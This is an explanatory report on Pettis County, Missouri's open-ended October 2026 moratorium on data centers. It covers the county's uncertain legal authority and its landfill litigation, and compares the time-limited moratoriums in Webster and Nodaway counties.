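# The Pettis County, Missouri, moratorium on data centers

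## What the Pettis County Commission decided in October 2026

On Thursday, October 15, 2026, the Pettis County Commission, the elected governing body of a county in central Missouri, passed a moratorium on data center development. A data center is a building or campus of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment they need. A moratorium is a temporary official halt to an activity, or to the processing of applications for it. The commission announced the decision in a press release the next day and gave no timeline. The moratorium lasts "until an economic development study, an environmental impact study, or both" are done, as the commission finds necessary (Shiner, 2026, *Pettis County Commission places moratorium on data centers*).

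That condition leaves the length of the pause to the commission. The commissioners decide whether the county needs one study or two, and since they announced no schedule, they presumably also decide when the work starts. The pause cannot expire before the consultants finish, as one with a fixed end date could, but it could last for years if nobody commissions a study. Farmers who want to sell to a developer and neighbors who dread one cannot know when it will end.

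Several other local governments in the region did set an end date. Geary County, Kansas, approved a one-year moratorium in June 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *County Commission approves moratorium on data center development*). Oak Grove, a Missouri city in eastern Jackson County, also chose one year, according to Bradshaw (2026, *'Just to give us a say'*). Webster County, Missouri, chose six months, and Harvey County, Kansas, chose nearly three years.

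Web searches did not find the commission's order, minutes of the October 15 meeting, or any news about the moratorium published after October 16. Without the order and minutes, it is hard to be sure how the commissioners voted, what reasons they gave, how they define a data center, or which land they meant to cover. It is also unclear whether a developer had approached the county.

The moratorium itself is poor evidence on that last point, because counties pass them both when nobody has applied to build a data center and when one is already under construction, and Pettis County could be in either situation. The Hutch Post's *Harvey County Commission places moratorium on data center developments* (2026) reports that Harvey County's commissioners voted unanimously for theirs in January 2026, when nobody had applied to build a data center on the land it covers. Webster County's commissioners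 passed theirs with a data center already under construction in the county, and Whitehurst (2026), in *County Adopts Six-Month Moratorium*, explained on the county's behalf that it was not meant to stop projects already under way.

### The county and its commission

Pettis County had about 43,000 residents at the 2020 census. Roughly half of them live in Sedalia, the county seat, which hosts the Missouri State Fair every August. Local officials want to keep and enlarge the county's industrial base. According to the county's website, the job of Economic Development Sedalia-Pettis County is to market the area to industrial companies looking to relocate and to retain those already there. The commissioners attended that organization's grand opening on September 30, 2026, along with the sheriff and Congressman Mark Alford. Fifteen days later, they put new data centers on hold.

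A Missouri county commission normally has three members: a presiding commissioner, whom the whole county elects, and two commissioners from districts. Most of the work is routine. For example, the Sedalia Democrat's *The Commission holds work session for proposed solar ordinance* lists the Pettis County commission's business for the week of September 28. The commissioners awarded a road bid to an excavating company, approved a change order on another project, heard a quarterly report from the county's University of Missouri Extension office and spent two sessions on the employee handbook. They also held a closed session on a legal matter, which the list does not identify. The list does not mention data centers, though the commission had two more weeks of business before the vote.

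On September 29, the commissioners held a work session on a proposed ordinance for solar energy, so they were already working on written rules for one large use of rural land when they took up data centers. For data centers, they began with a moratorium and a call for studies.

A county commission's formal written decision is called an order. Pettis County has previously used an order to regulate solid waste, which also worried residents. KMMO (2025) reported a circuit court ruling on those solid waste rules.

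### What a data center is, and why companies want more of them

Websites, bank transfers and stored photographs all depend on servers, and data centers long predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. AI has changed how many data centers companies want and how large they want them to be. To train a modern AI model, a developer runs many thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. Answering users' requests takes more chips, which run around the clock for as long as people use the model. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the operator must remove with fans, chilled water or another cooling system.

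A data center's size is usually given as the amount of electricity it can draw at one moment, in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Averaged over a year, a typical American home draws a little over one kilowatt, so a data center running steadily at 100 MW uses about as much electricity as 80,000 homes. Pettis County has only about 43,000 people. Companies have planned AI campuses several times the size of a 100 MW data center.

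A project on this scale may also need a substation, new transmission lines, water and wastewater works, and backup generators, so the definition in a moratorium matters. If the commissioners defined a data center as the building that holds the servers, a company might still build the substation next door during the pause. A very loose definition could cover the server room of a hospital or a school district. In the same week as the Pettis County vote, the planning and zoning commission in Springfield, in southwest Missouri, considered data center definitions and a moratorium as separate items, both of which were to go next to the city council (Drew, 2026, *Springfield P&Z considers data center definitions and moratorium*).

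Belleau (2026), in *Residents fill information gaps as data centers come knocking*, named Amazon and Google among the companies building data centers in Missouri and found that many communities had more questions than answers about them. Änna Farrar of Warren County, who runs a daycare in her home, researches data centers herself while the children nap.

### Land, zoning and taxes

The Pettis County commissioners announced a halt to data center development "in the county". In everyday speech that phrase includes Sedalia, but the city council makes the ordinary decisions about land use inside Sedalia's limits, and a county has much less power over land inside a city than outside one. Harvey County and Webster County both stated that their moratoriums apply to unincorporated areas, which are outside any city or town and have the county as their local government.

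Planning and zoning rules divide land into districts and set what an owner may build in each. In a farming district, the rules might allow houses and barns outright, allow a quarry only with a special permit, and forbid a factory. In a county with zoning, a developer generally has to apply for permission to build something the district does not already allow, and the county can suspend that application process. Under Geary County's moratorium, officials stopped accepting, processing and approving certain applications for data centers and alternative energy facilities until they had the facts to decide whether to write data centers into the zoning regulations, ban them or do something else. Not every Missouri county has zoning, and a county without it may have no application to refuse. Pettis County's website has a page for planning and zoning regulations, but that alone does not establish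 how far the county's legal power over land extends.

Taxes are an issue because a data center can have a high assessed value, and local governments in Missouri, especially school districts, rely on property tax. To attract a large project, a city or county may offer a Chapter 100 agreement, named for the chapter of state law that authorizes it. The local government issues bonds for the project, typically takes legal title to the property, and leases it back to the company. Publicly owned property is exempt from property tax, so the company saves some or all of the tax it would otherwise owe during the lease. In return, it often makes a payment in lieu of taxes, a negotiated sum for the local governments that would have shared the tax.

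Whether residents gain from such a deal depends on the size of the payment, what the project costs the county in roads and services, and whether the company would have come without the discount. An economic study could try to estimate all three, but the last is the hardest because the company knows the answer and has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

### The political setting

The Pettis County vote followed a summer of organized opposition to data centers. Edgell (2026), in *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns against lawmakers*, reported that by early September 2026 opponents in the two states came from across the political spectrum, and that local officials were hurrying to draft regulations while answering accusations of secrecy. On September 16, scores of protesters filled the rotunda of the Missouri Capitol, then marched through the surrounding streets and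 stopped beside the Governor's Mansion. Their main demand was a moratorium, according to Sanders (2026) in *QUESTION OF THE DAY*. In Blue Springs, near Oak Grove, a resident was pushing for a public vote on future data center proposals.

Voters elsewhere got that chance on November 3, 2026, less than three weeks after the Pettis County commissioners acted. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers across the United States, and voters sided against the data centers on nearly all of them. The results probably overstate how the average county would vote, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people have already organized against a project.

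## What power the county has: the Pettis County landfill order in court

Pettis County has tried before to keep out a lawful private development by order. In February 2022, its commissioners adopted solid waste rules that a judge later found left nowhere in the county for a new landfill. They have been in court over those rules ever since, and in October 2025 they lost the most important part of the case.

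A news search found no court challenge to the data center moratorium. Opponents of a proposed data center in Festus, south of St. Louis, are suing that city and the developer, but their suit concerns a project rather than a moratorium. *Data center summary judgment hearing set* (Carbery) reported a hearing in that case for December 10, 2026. The landfill case is a better guide to how a Missouri judge might treat the moratorium, though an imperfect one, because Missouri law gives counties express power over solid waste, with no obvious counterpart for data centers.

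Express power matters because most Missouri counties have only the authority that the legislature has granted them, according to *Authority of Third-Class Counties to Adopt a Nuisance Abatement Ordinance* (2024), a Network for Public Health Law memo on local health powers. A few counties with their own charters are exceptions, but Pettis is not one of them. Cities have broader authority because state law gives them a general "police power" to legislate for the public good. If a developer sued over the moratorium, the commissioners would have to name the statute that let them pass it.

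### Whether Pettis County has zoning

Zoning law would be the natural choice, but the evidence on whether Pettis County has zoning is mixed. The county's *Planning and Zoning* web page describes an office "responsible for land use regulations, zoning ordinances, and development standards" in unincorporated areas. The page contains no regulations, only a notice that information is coming soon and that questions should go to the county commission.

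The commissioners described the county very differently in 2021 or early 2022, while they were negotiating with a landfill company. In a press release that KSIS Radio published as *Pettis County Considers County Ordinance, Host Agreement for Solid Waste Disposal*, they wrote that residents clearly "did not want to impose Planning and Zoning restrictions across the entire County."

The company later sued, arguing, among other things, that the county's landfill rules amounted to a zoning ordinance, which the commissioners could not adopt without a public vote. The Missouri Court of Appeals listed that argument in its May 2026 opinion, *Pettis County Development Company, LLC v. Pettis County* (FindLaw). The argument suggests that the county's voters had not approved zoning, since it would make little sense if they had.

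Pettis County most likely had no countywide zoning when the landfill dispute began and still has none, and the web page is probably a placeholder. But voters could have approved zoning since then, or the commissioners could be preparing to ask them to. The county clerk's election records would settle the question.

### How a Missouri county adopts zoning

Chapter 64 of the state statutes requires a county that wants zoning to hold an election first. The chapter contains one procedure for counties of the second and third class and an alternative for any county without a charter. A county's class depends on its property valuation, and one below $600 million is third class. Pettis County's class makes little difference here, because the vote comes first under both procedures. In second- and third-class counties, the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Planning or zoning to be adopted only after approval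 by voters* (2017) requires the commissioners to put the question on the ballot before they adopt any plan or create a planning commission. For the alternative procedure, the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Creation of county zoning program* (2019) gives the ballot wording as "Shall county zoning be adopted?" A majority of the votes cast is enough.

City residents also vote on county planning, even though the rules will not apply to them. The Southeast Missourian (2000) reported that residents of Cape Girardeau County's two main cities could vote when the county put planning on the ballot in November 2000. In Pettis County, that would give Sedalia, which has about half the population, a large say over what farmers may do with their fields.

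If the measure passes, the county needs a planning commission. Under the Missouri Revised Statutes' *County planning commission* (2019), its members are the county highway engineer and one resident from the unincorporated part of each township. The county commissioners appoint the residents to four-year terms. Members are unpaid except for an attendance fee of at most $25 a meeting.

This body drafts the zoning order and the map of districts. It must then hold a public hearing in every township the draft affects, with copies available beforehand. Within 90 days after the last hearing, it must send a proposed order to the county commission, which may adopt the proposal, change it or send it back. If a city with its own zoning files a protest about land within a mile and a half of its limits, the commissioners can zone that land only by a recorded vote of all members, with their reasons in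 the minutes. *County commission, powers* (2017), in the Missouri Revised Statutes, sets out these steps, and the procedure for second- and third-class counties is almost word for word the same.

Voters can also end zoning later. In April 2026, one Missouri county's ballot included the question "Shall county planning and zoning be continued?", according to the public radio station KSMU.

Adopting zoning could easily take a year, since it requires an election, a new commission, a draft and a round of township hearings. A developer with land under contract could break ground in that time. This gives a county without zoning the strongest reason to want a moratorium, though it also has the weakest legal basis for passing one. A county that already has zoning can stop processing applications under rules it plainly has the power to administer. But a developer could argue that a moratorium changes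 the zoning plan or its regulations, which Chapter 64 lets commissioners do only after notice and a hearing.

### What a county can do without zoning

Callaway County, also in central Missouri, shows how little power over development a county may have without zoning. Its officials tell builders that the county has adopted neither planning nor zoning and requires no building or occupancy permits on unincorporated land. It does have sewage and floodplain ordinances. A data center developer would have to comply with both, but neither would let the county refuse a well-designed project on high ground.

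Pettis County may be in the same position on building permits. The official index to Chapter 64 of the Missouri Revised Statutes, *County Planning*, lists the sections on county building permits under a heading for first- and second-class counties only. If Pettis is third class, the commissioners probably have no authority to issue building permits and so cannot delay a data center by withholding one.

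Section 192.300 sounds broader. It lets county commissions and county health boards make their own health rules, and breaking a commission's rule is a misdemeanor. The News Tribune reported that the head of the Pettis County health center cited this power after the health board voted on Covid measures in August 2020.

The power is narrow, though. The current text, *Counties may make additional health rules* (2021) in the Missouri Revised Statutes, has been in force since June 2021. Under it, a rule must tend to enhance public health and prevent infectious or otherwise dangerous diseases from entering the county. Courts require a rule to do both. In *City of Olivette v. St. Louis County* (2017), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that St. Louis County could not use the section to set minimum standards for police departments. A county health rule also may not conflict with the state health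 department's rules or hold farms to stricter standards than state environmental law does.

A data center moratorium is hard to fit into that text. People who live near data centers usually complain about noise, water use and electric bills, which are not diseases. Diesel exhaust from backup generators is a real health concern, so a rule about generators would have a better chance than a halt to all construction. The county would still have to explain what disease the rule was keeping out.

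It should be easy to check whether the commissioners relied on this section, because a commission that adopts a health rule must publish it in a county newspaper in three successive weeks, within 30 days of the order. For an order of October 15, the deadline was in mid-November.

Nuisance law gives the county less power. The legislature has authorized twelve named counties to pass ordinances against trash, derelict vehicles and overgrown lots, and Pettis was not among them as of the Network for Public Health Law's memo. Section 49.650 lets counties without charters pass nuisance ordinances for county property, but that does not cover a data center on private land. The section also bars those counties from regulating public utilities and rural electric cooperatives, which would own much of the equipment that brings power to a data center.

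The commissioners' legal position is strongest when they refuse to make a deal. A company that wants a Chapter 100 agreement needs a local government to sign it, and the commissioners can decline, either outright or until the studies are done. If the moratorium only did that, it would be hard to challenge in court, but it would not stop a company that was willing to pay full property tax or one whose land a nearby city agreed to annex.

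### The landfill and the order

Presidio Environmental Services began planning its landfill in 2019 or 2020 through a subsidiary, Pettis County Development Company. The site covers 628 acres near La Monte, a small city west of Sedalia. The Missouri Department of Natural Resources (2026) places it about two and a half miles east of La Monte, though local news reports have often placed it to the north. According to KBIA's *Missouri permits new landfill near Sedalia* (2026), the landfill itself would take up about 90 acres, with roads, drainage and monitoring equipment on the rest. State geologists gave the site preliminary approval in March 2021.

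At first the county seemed willing to accept the landfill. During 2021 and early 2022, the commissioners negotiated a "host agreement" under which Presidio would pay the county a fee for each ton of waste, in place of other charges the county might impose. The company would also limit odor, noise and litter, keep set distances from homes and property lines, and take household waste free one day a year. In the press release about residents' dislike of zoning, the commissioners called the agreement the best path forward and wrote that the state had the technical expertise to regulate landfills without extra county rules.

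Nobody signed the agreement. Residents objected to the landfill, and on February 24, 2022, the commissioners adopted a solid waste order. It required landfills to be at least three miles from cities and towns, schools, churches, recreational areas and platted subdivisions, and at least three-quarters of a mile from occupied homes. The county would allow only one solid waste facility to operate at a time. It would not issue its own permit until the state had issued a permit to operate, and owners could not transfer their permits. Operators would pay $2,000 a year plus $1.50 per ton, get county approval for their truck routes and keep those roads free of litter. The order exempted any facility already in operation, which meant the existing landfill outside Sedalia.

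Of the order's restrictions, the three-mile rule excluded the most land. A circle with that radius around one church covers about 28 square miles, and the county covers about 680. A few dozen well-scattered churches, schools and subdivisions would be enough to rule out the whole county.

The commissioners defended the order as necessary to protect the county's air, water and environment, according to the radio station KMMO (2022). By then they faced two lawsuits. Presidio had sued in federal court in May 2022, but web searches did not turn up the outcome of that case. Mid-Missouri Waste Systems, which also wanted to build a landfill in the county, had sued in state court the same month. Presidio joined the state case that November, and the court moved it to Moniteau County at Presidio's request. Missouri's rules make such a move easier in counties with fewer than 75,000 people, so a data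 center developer could probably get one too. Mid-Missouri Waste Systems dropped its claims in March 2025, leaving Presidio to continue alone.

### The rulings

The first ruling went mostly the county's way. By the county's account, the Moniteau County court found on April 10, 2024, that the order substantially conformed to state law and state solid waste regulations, with one minor exception. The commissioners announced an important victory in a press release, which Mix 92.3 published as *Pettis County's Solid Waste Ordinance is Valid, Circuit Court Says* (2024). The Court of Appeals later dated the ruling to 2023, probably by mistake, and described it as a partial win for Presidio, because the exception was the order's ban on transferring permits, although state regulations allow transfers. Both descriptions can be right. The court had compared the order with state law in general terms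 and had not decided whether the rules were valid as applied to the landfills that companies wanted to build.

That question came up at a trial in June 2025, and Judge Kenneth Hayden ruled on October 8. He struck down four provisions by KMMO's count (2025), covering the setbacks, the permit sequence and the ban on transfers. He found that the setbacks made it impossible to put a landfill anywhere in the county. The permit sequence left applicants stuck, because the county would not issue a permit before the state did, while state law required the Department of Natural Resources to verify that a project complied with local rules before issuing its own. Hayden reasoned that state law plainly allows new landfills, and that a county may not prohibit what state law permits.

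He was also unimpressed by how the commissioners had arrived at their numbers. Earlier drafts had shorter setbacks, and the county had not hired consultants to study whether landfills harmed residents' health, as it claimed. At public hearings, people had raised trash fires, the height of the landfill and the safety of drinking water sources, but the commissioners addressed none of these in the final order.

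Hayden upheld much of the order, including the truck route and litter rules, and found a rational basis for exempting the existing landfill. He rejected Presidio's claims that the commissioners had given too little public notice, had skipped steps that state law requires before a county regulates solid waste, and had passed a zoning ordinance without a vote. He also upheld the limit of one facility at a time, calling it "regulatory and not prohibitory." That part is puzzling because, if the existing landfill counts toward the limit, the limit alone keeps Presidio out for as long as that landfill stays open. The exemption may mean that it does not count.

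Both sides appealed. In January 2026 the Court of Appeals put Hayden's ruling on hold, so the county could keep enforcing the whole order (KMMO, 2026). State Representative Brad Pollitt of Sedalia had filed a bill to let counties adopt rules like Pettis County's, which suggests that even the county's allies were not sure existing law supported it.

On May 26, 2026, the Court of Appeals dismissed both appeals without deciding that question, because Hayden had decided only part of the case. Presidio was also asking for compensation and for an exemption based on the work it had already done, and those claims arose from the same facts as the ones Hayden had resolved. Under Missouri procedure, the parties had to finish the whole dispute in the trial court before appealing any of it. The judges also lifted their hold, so Hayden's injunction took effect again.

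On the same day, the Department of Natural Resources issued Presidio's construction permit. KBIA reports that the landfill would be Missouri's first new solid waste disposal facility in more than two decades. Nine days later the commissioners amended their order to comply with Hayden's ruling but promised residents that they would pursue "every lawful avenue available," in a statement carried in KSIS Radio's *Pettis County Commission Amends Solid Waste Management Ordinance* (2026). In August they sued the department, accusing it of issuing the permit prematurely, according to Shiner's *Pettis County sues DNR over construction permits for landfill* (2026).

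The trial court had scheduled the trial of Presidio's remaining claims for October 28, 2026. The company's lawyer told the Court of Appeals that it would seek damages for the time when the unlawful provisions blocked its project. Presidio had spent about $10 million on planning and permits by the end of 2024, but any award would also depend on other factors, such as how much the order reduced the land's value. Web searches found no report of a verdict or settlement. The commissioners passed the data center moratorium 13 days before the trial date, so they halted a second kind of development before they knew how much the earlier order would cost the county.

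### What carries over to data centers

Hayden's main reason for striking down the setbacks does not apply well to data centers. He could hold that the county was prohibiting what state law permits because Missouri has a detailed system for approving landfills. A company applies, state engineers review the design, and the department issues a permit. Missouri has no equivalent permit for data centers. A developer will need state permits for particular equipment, such as large backup generators, but those are not a state decision that data centers may be built. The conflict over the order of permits could not arise in the same form either.

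But the county also loses the advantage it had in the landfill case. State law provides for counties to write their own solid waste rules and requires the state to check projects against them. Hayden could therefore uphold the fees, truck routes and other terms because the county clearly had the power to impose them. The commissioners would need some other power to halt data centers, and neither the health statute nor the nuisance statutes seem to fit well. If the county has no zoning, this is the moratorium's weakest point, and a developer's lawyer would probably raise it first.

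The commissioners could reply that Hayden rejected the argument about zoning without a vote. That part of his ruling is the most useful to them because it means a county can restrict where one kind of facility goes without adopting zoning for everything. But if he rejected the argument because solid waste law separately authorizes counties to regulate landfills, a data center developer could make the same argument and win. A trial judge's decision also does not bind other judges, and Presidio may be able to raise the argument again on appeal once the whole case is over.

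Hayden's complaint about missing evidence matters more for any rules that follow the moratorium than for the moratorium itself. The commissioners wrote landfill rules without a study and lost in court. This time they have called for studies first, though the landfill case may not be the reason. If they later limit noise or set minimum distances from homes, a consultant's measurements would make those numbers much easier to defend. A map of where the rules would still allow data centers would also help, since the three-mile rule failed once a judge considered where it left room for a landfill. But a study can't give the county a legal power it lacks.

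A data center developer might raise Presidio's other claims, which were still undecided when the Court of Appeals ruled. Presidio argued that it had done enough work on the site before February 2022 to have a right to continue, and that the county could not encourage the project and then forbid it. Only a company that has already spent money or received assurances can make those arguments. If no developer had approached Pettis County before October 15, no one can make them.

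### The missing end date

The lack of an end date could hurt the county most if a landowner claimed compensation. The U.S. Constitution requires governments to pay for property they take, and a regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a government may owe money even for a temporary taking, and Presidio wants damages of that kind.

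Moratoriums usually survive takings claims. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court considered two moratoriums that together stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while officials wrote a regional plan. The Court ruled that such a delay is not automatically a taking, and that courts should weigh a moratorium's length along with its other circumstances. It added that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

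By that standard, Pettis County is in a fairly strong position. The Tahoe landowners could build almost nothing, while a Pettis County farmer can still farm the land, build on it or sell it to anyone who does not want a data center. The farmer loses only the higher price a data center company might have paid, and courts seldom order compensation for that alone. The county's position would weaken with time, especially if no study was under way. The commissioners justify the pause by saying they need more information, and if they had not hired a consultant after two years, a judge could reasonably doubt that they were trying to get it.

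A developer would also point out that only the commissioners can end the pause. Shiner reported that it lasts until they have whatever studies they find necessary, and a company cannot meet that condition by submitting a better design or paying a fee. Hayden objected to a similar requirement in the landfill order, one that no applicant could meet, but he struck it down because it conflicted with state permit law, not because it was unfair.

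The commissioners could fix most of this at little cost by setting a date, hiring a consultant and extending the pause in public if the work ran late. That would help them against a claim for compensation but not with the question of authority, because a county that can't legally stop data centers indefinitely can't stop them for six months either.

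## Rural counties that set a time limit: Webster and Nodaway

Two rural Missouri counties had already adopted six-month moratoriums on data centers when the Pettis County commissioners voted. Webster County, which is just east of Springfield and has about 39,000 residents, adopted its moratorium on June 16, 2026. Nodaway County, which is on the Iowa border and has about 21,000 residents, followed on July 21. Neither has countywide zoning, so their commissioners faced the same legal problem that Pettis County probably has. Webster County's commissioners admitted publicly that they might have little power over data centers. Nodaway County's commissioners approved a six-page order that cites several statutes, any of which a court might find too narrow.

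### The project on Rifle Range Road

Webster County's dispute began in spring 2026, when residents learned from a social media post that a developer was planning a data center on Rifle Range Road, outside the county seat of Marshfield. The county commissioners had not heard of it either. The county has no zoning, so the developer may not have needed to apply for county approval, which probably explains how the project got so far without the commissioners' knowledge.

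On May 6, *Commission's Statement on Data Centers* (Pickel, 2026) relayed the developer's description of the project. The building would measure roughly 70 by 200 feet on a five-acre site. Its closed-loop cooling system, which recirculates the same water, would need a few hundred gallons a month from a residential-style well. The developer promised that the noise would be no worse than commercial air conditioning, with an earthen berm to muffle it, and had not asked for a tax break. The commissioners concluded that this was not one of the "hyperscale" data centers people had read about, and that many subdivisions would do more environmental harm.

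All of those figures came from the developer, Trent Overhue, and the statement left out the most informative one, how much electricity the data center would use. Overhue said at a panel in June that the project came together quickly once the local utility disclosed a lot of unused capacity at a nearby substation, according to Biz 417 (2026). That explains the choice of site but not how much of the capacity he plans to use.

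Opponents also worried about what might come later. Shaw (2026), in *It's Webster County's Decision*, a local radio commentary, pointed out that the site has plenty of room for expansion. The building would cover only about 6% of the five acres, based on the dimensions the county published. The well also has spare capacity, since at its stated 20 gallons a minute it could pump a month's supply in less than half an hour.

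The commissioners spent May gathering information. They moved a meeting to the high school auditorium to fit the expected crowd. They also asked state and federal agencies about the project and posted two replies, one from the Department of Natural Resources on groundwater and one from the Department of Conservation. On May 18 they visited a data center in McDonald County, in the state's southwest corner, partly to hear how loud it was. Whitehurst (2026), in *Commission*, shared their video of the visit but stressed that the McDonald County facility was not the same as the one near Marshfield. This work probably cost the county very little, but it fell well short of a noise or groundwater study.

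### What Webster County paused, and what it left alone

Webster County residents wanted new county rules and a 12-month halt to the project. On May 14, the commissioners were considering hiring outside litigation counsel to find out whether even a moratorium on future projects would be legal. They thought the county's nuisance power might let them control noise, and cited section 49.950(3) of the state statutes, probably meaning section 49.650. On May 19, in an update on the county's website, they wrote that the residents' proposed ordinances raised "significant questions" about the county's authority.

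The moratorium they adopted in June is half as long as residents wanted. Besides data centers, it covers solar and wind energy systems and battery storage on unincorporated land. The dispute began with a data center, but the moratorium also affects farmers who hope to lease fields to solar companies.

The data center that started the dispute can go ahead because, Whitehurst said in the county's announcement, the commissioners recognized that they had limited authority over a project already under construction. They were probably right, since a builder who has lawfully started work has a stronger version of the claim that Presidio is making about its landfill in Pettis County, and Webster County had no zoning rules for Overhue to break. Shaw reported in June that the data center had been due to open that month but local opposition had stalled it.

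According to the announcement, the county still had to work out "what tools, if any, are legally available" for future projects, and the commissioners had not decided whether permanent rules would be lawful or practical. A developer's lawyer could quote those lines in court as evidence that the commissioners acted first and looked for the authority afterward. The lines could also help the county by making it easier to believe that the commissioners were trying to learn something and were not using a study to disguise a ban.

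The moratorium should expire around December 16, 2026. Web searches in early December found no extension or permanent rules. The presiding commissioner elected in November does not take office until January, so the current commissioners have to decide whether to extend the moratorium.

### The lawsuits involving the Webster County developer

Overhue has since gone to court, though apparently not over the Webster County moratorium. The Marshfield Mail's *Digital Infrastructure Developer Sues Webster County Candidate* (2026) reports that in October he filed a defamation suit against a candidate for presiding commissioner. By then he and companies associated with him were involved in four lawsuits in four counties, according to Drew's *Contentions over data center development prompt suits across the Ozarks* (2026).

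One of his companies did challenge a moratorium in neighboring Greene County, arguing that the moratorium was hurting its business and suggesting that it was illegal. Drew (2026) reported on November 10, in *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*, that a judge had denied the company an injunction. This case is a closer guide to Pettis County's situation than the Festus suit because it concerns a county's moratorium.

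The ruling does not necessarily mean that the moratorium is lawful. A judge can deny an injunction for other reasons, for example because money could make up for the company's losses later. Greene County's lawyers can also cite its planning and zoning power, which Webster and Nodaway counties lack, so even a final victory for Greene County might not protect an unzoned county.

### The project south of Maryville

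The data center proposed for Nodaway County would be far larger. Representatives of ReLoad, a Chicago company, met the commissioners in December 2025 to discuss it. The public still had few details in March, according to KXCV-KRNW's *With little public notice, data center developers consider Nodaway County* (2026). The company, now named Scale Microgrids, later presented its plans at an open house, according to KQ2's *Nodaway County Commissioners hold meeting with Scale Microgrids about proposed data center*.

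The project, White Cloud Acres, is a proposed $6.3 billion AI data center about eight miles south of Maryville, the county seat. A 600 MW natural gas plant next door would power it. Running steadily, a plant that size could supply about 480,000 homes; the county has 21,000 people. Sheridan Express' *$6 Billion Data Center Proposed for Southern Nodaway County* (2026) put construction at ten years and the facility's life at about 35.

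Water was one of residents' main concerns, and the published figures are hard to reconcile. Dan Scheffler, the company's vice president of development, described another closed-loop cooling system, which would take 1.5 million gallons to fill. Every three years, the company would drain 30% of the water and haul it to an industrial wastewater facility. Toilets and other domestic uses would need at most 12,000 gallons a day. But the local water district wrote in a position paper that the developer had requested about 100,000 gallons a day.

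Replacing 30% of the cooling water every three years works out to about 400 gallons a day. Together with the domestic use, that is about an eighth of the request. The rest could be for the gas plant, water lost during treatment or a safety margin, and the commissioners could ask the company which it is.

The water source was also undecided. Scheffler said the company planned to use reclaimed water from Maryville's treatment plant and purify it on site. The water district was also considering an expanded supply from Maryville, an existing line belonging to the electric utility Evergy, and water from the 102 River. It had ruled out groundwater. An engineering firm was finishing a feasibility study that the developer paid for.

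The company estimated that the project would generate $1.1 billion in taxes over 35 years, including about $900 million for the South Nodaway School District, an average of nearly $26 million a year. The district would receive less if the county granted a tax reduction that the estimate does not include.

Residents also found gaps in the noise evidence. The company said the nearest house was 2,220 feet away and all the others were more than half a mile away. Billy Mires, a rancher, objected that the company's sound study left out the gas plant. The order the commissioners later adopted covers both the gas plant and the data center, which is a good reason to measure noise from both in any study done during the moratorium.

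### What the Nodaway County order forbids

In early June, Nodaway County's commissioners were weighing three options for a moratorium of six to twelve months, strictly for research, according to Sheridan Express' *Nodaway County Commission Weighing Data Center Moratorium Options* (2026). They voted unanimously for six months on July 21. The text is public as the Nodaway County Commission's *An Order and Ordinance Enacting a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*, so readers can see its exact terms, which they can't do for Pettis County's moratorium.

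The order bans building, converting or expanding any data center on unincorporated land, or starting new operations at one. It applies to a building or group of buildings used substantially for processing or storing data if the facility covers at least 2,500 square feet or has at least 250 kilowatts of computing capacity. These thresholds are low enough that the Rifle Range Road building would exceed the one for floor area more than five times over. A business can still have a server room for its own operations if the room stays under the power limit and takes up no more than 2,500 square feet.

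The ban also covers anything built largely to serve a data center, even on another site, including substations, power lines, gas plants, solar farms, batteries and waterworks. Scale Microgrids therefore could not avoid the order by building the power plant first.

This part of the order may be hard to enforce against utilities. The commissioners exempted utilities' core operations but not data center equipment that a utility owns. Section 49.650, one of the main statutes they relied on, does not let the county regulate utilities. If Evergy wanted to build a substation for the data center, it would have a good argument that the county could not stop it.

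A data center is exempt if it already existed on the day of the vote or if its developer had physically started building by then. Foundation work and the installation of permanent infrastructure count as building, but grading the site and spending money on design do not. Scale Microgrids had been developing its project for months and held an option to buy the land but had not bought it, so it was far from qualifying.

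The moratorium ends on January 21, 2027, unless the commissioners end it sooner or extend it. An extension requires a public meeting with proper notice and written findings, and can last at most six more months. If a company builds anyway, the county can seek a court order to stop the work and try to recover its legal costs.

Even a full-year moratorium might not delay the project much. In its position paper, the water district expected permits by the second quarter of 2027 and construction to start in the fourth quarter, and an extended moratorium would end in July. Those dates may refer only to the water supply, but a data center that needs 100,000 gallons a day can't open without that supply.

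### The powers behind the order

Most of the order's findings are questions the commissioners want to answer, not established harms. They want to know how a data center would affect the electric grid and water supplies, and whether neighbors would suffer from light or noise. They also list stormwater runoff, property values and hazards to emergency crews. These concerns are good reasons for a study but weaker support for permanent limits, as the Pettis County commissioners learned when Judge Hayden criticized their landfill setbacks.

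The commissioners based the moratorium on the county's power to make health rules under section 192.300, which they stretched to cover noise, generator exhaust and water quality. They also ordered the county to publish the text in a newspaper on the schedule that section sets for health rules, which suggests that their lawyer took the health power seriously as a basis for the moratorium.

They read section 49.650 as giving a county power over more than its own land and buildings. The order paraphrases the section as allowing a county to pass ordinances on its "property, affairs, and local government" that concern nuisances, storm water, economic development or emergencies. A lawyer could argue that flooding or noise from a private data center is a county affair.

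The storm water power fits best, because acres of roof and pavement change how land drains, but it supports a drainage rule much more easily than a ban on building. The power to promote economic development "for job creation purposes" is a strange basis for delaying a $6.3 billion project. The nuisance and storm water powers also exclude agricultural property, and a company with an option on farmland might argue that its site is still agricultural.

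Under the order, zoning is a fallback that voters may consider if the commissioners decide milder measures won't meet the county's needs. The order also mentions a statute that lets a county create a temporary planning commission, for the county or a single township, before any election on zoning. Creating one could give officials a head start on drafting rules, though six months is still very little time to finish them and hold a vote.

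Pettis County's lawyers would have had much the same statutes to choose from. If the October 15 order cites section 49.650 or section 192.300, it probably has the same weaknesses as Nodaway County's.

### Moving dirt and moving trees

Before the July vote, opponents asked several times what Scale Microgrids could do on the site during the moratorium. Presiding Commissioner Bill Walker said the company could not move dirt or build, but could probably remove trees because the land was private property. KXCV-KRNW's *Nodaway County commissioners approves a six month moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported the exchange.

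The order does not clearly support Walker on grading. It bans construction but mentions grading only in the exemption, where the commissioners specified that it does not count as starting construction. A developer could argue that the order therefore allows grading. The county could answer that this definition applies only to the exemption, and that the order also forbids establishing a data center, which begins with leveling the site.

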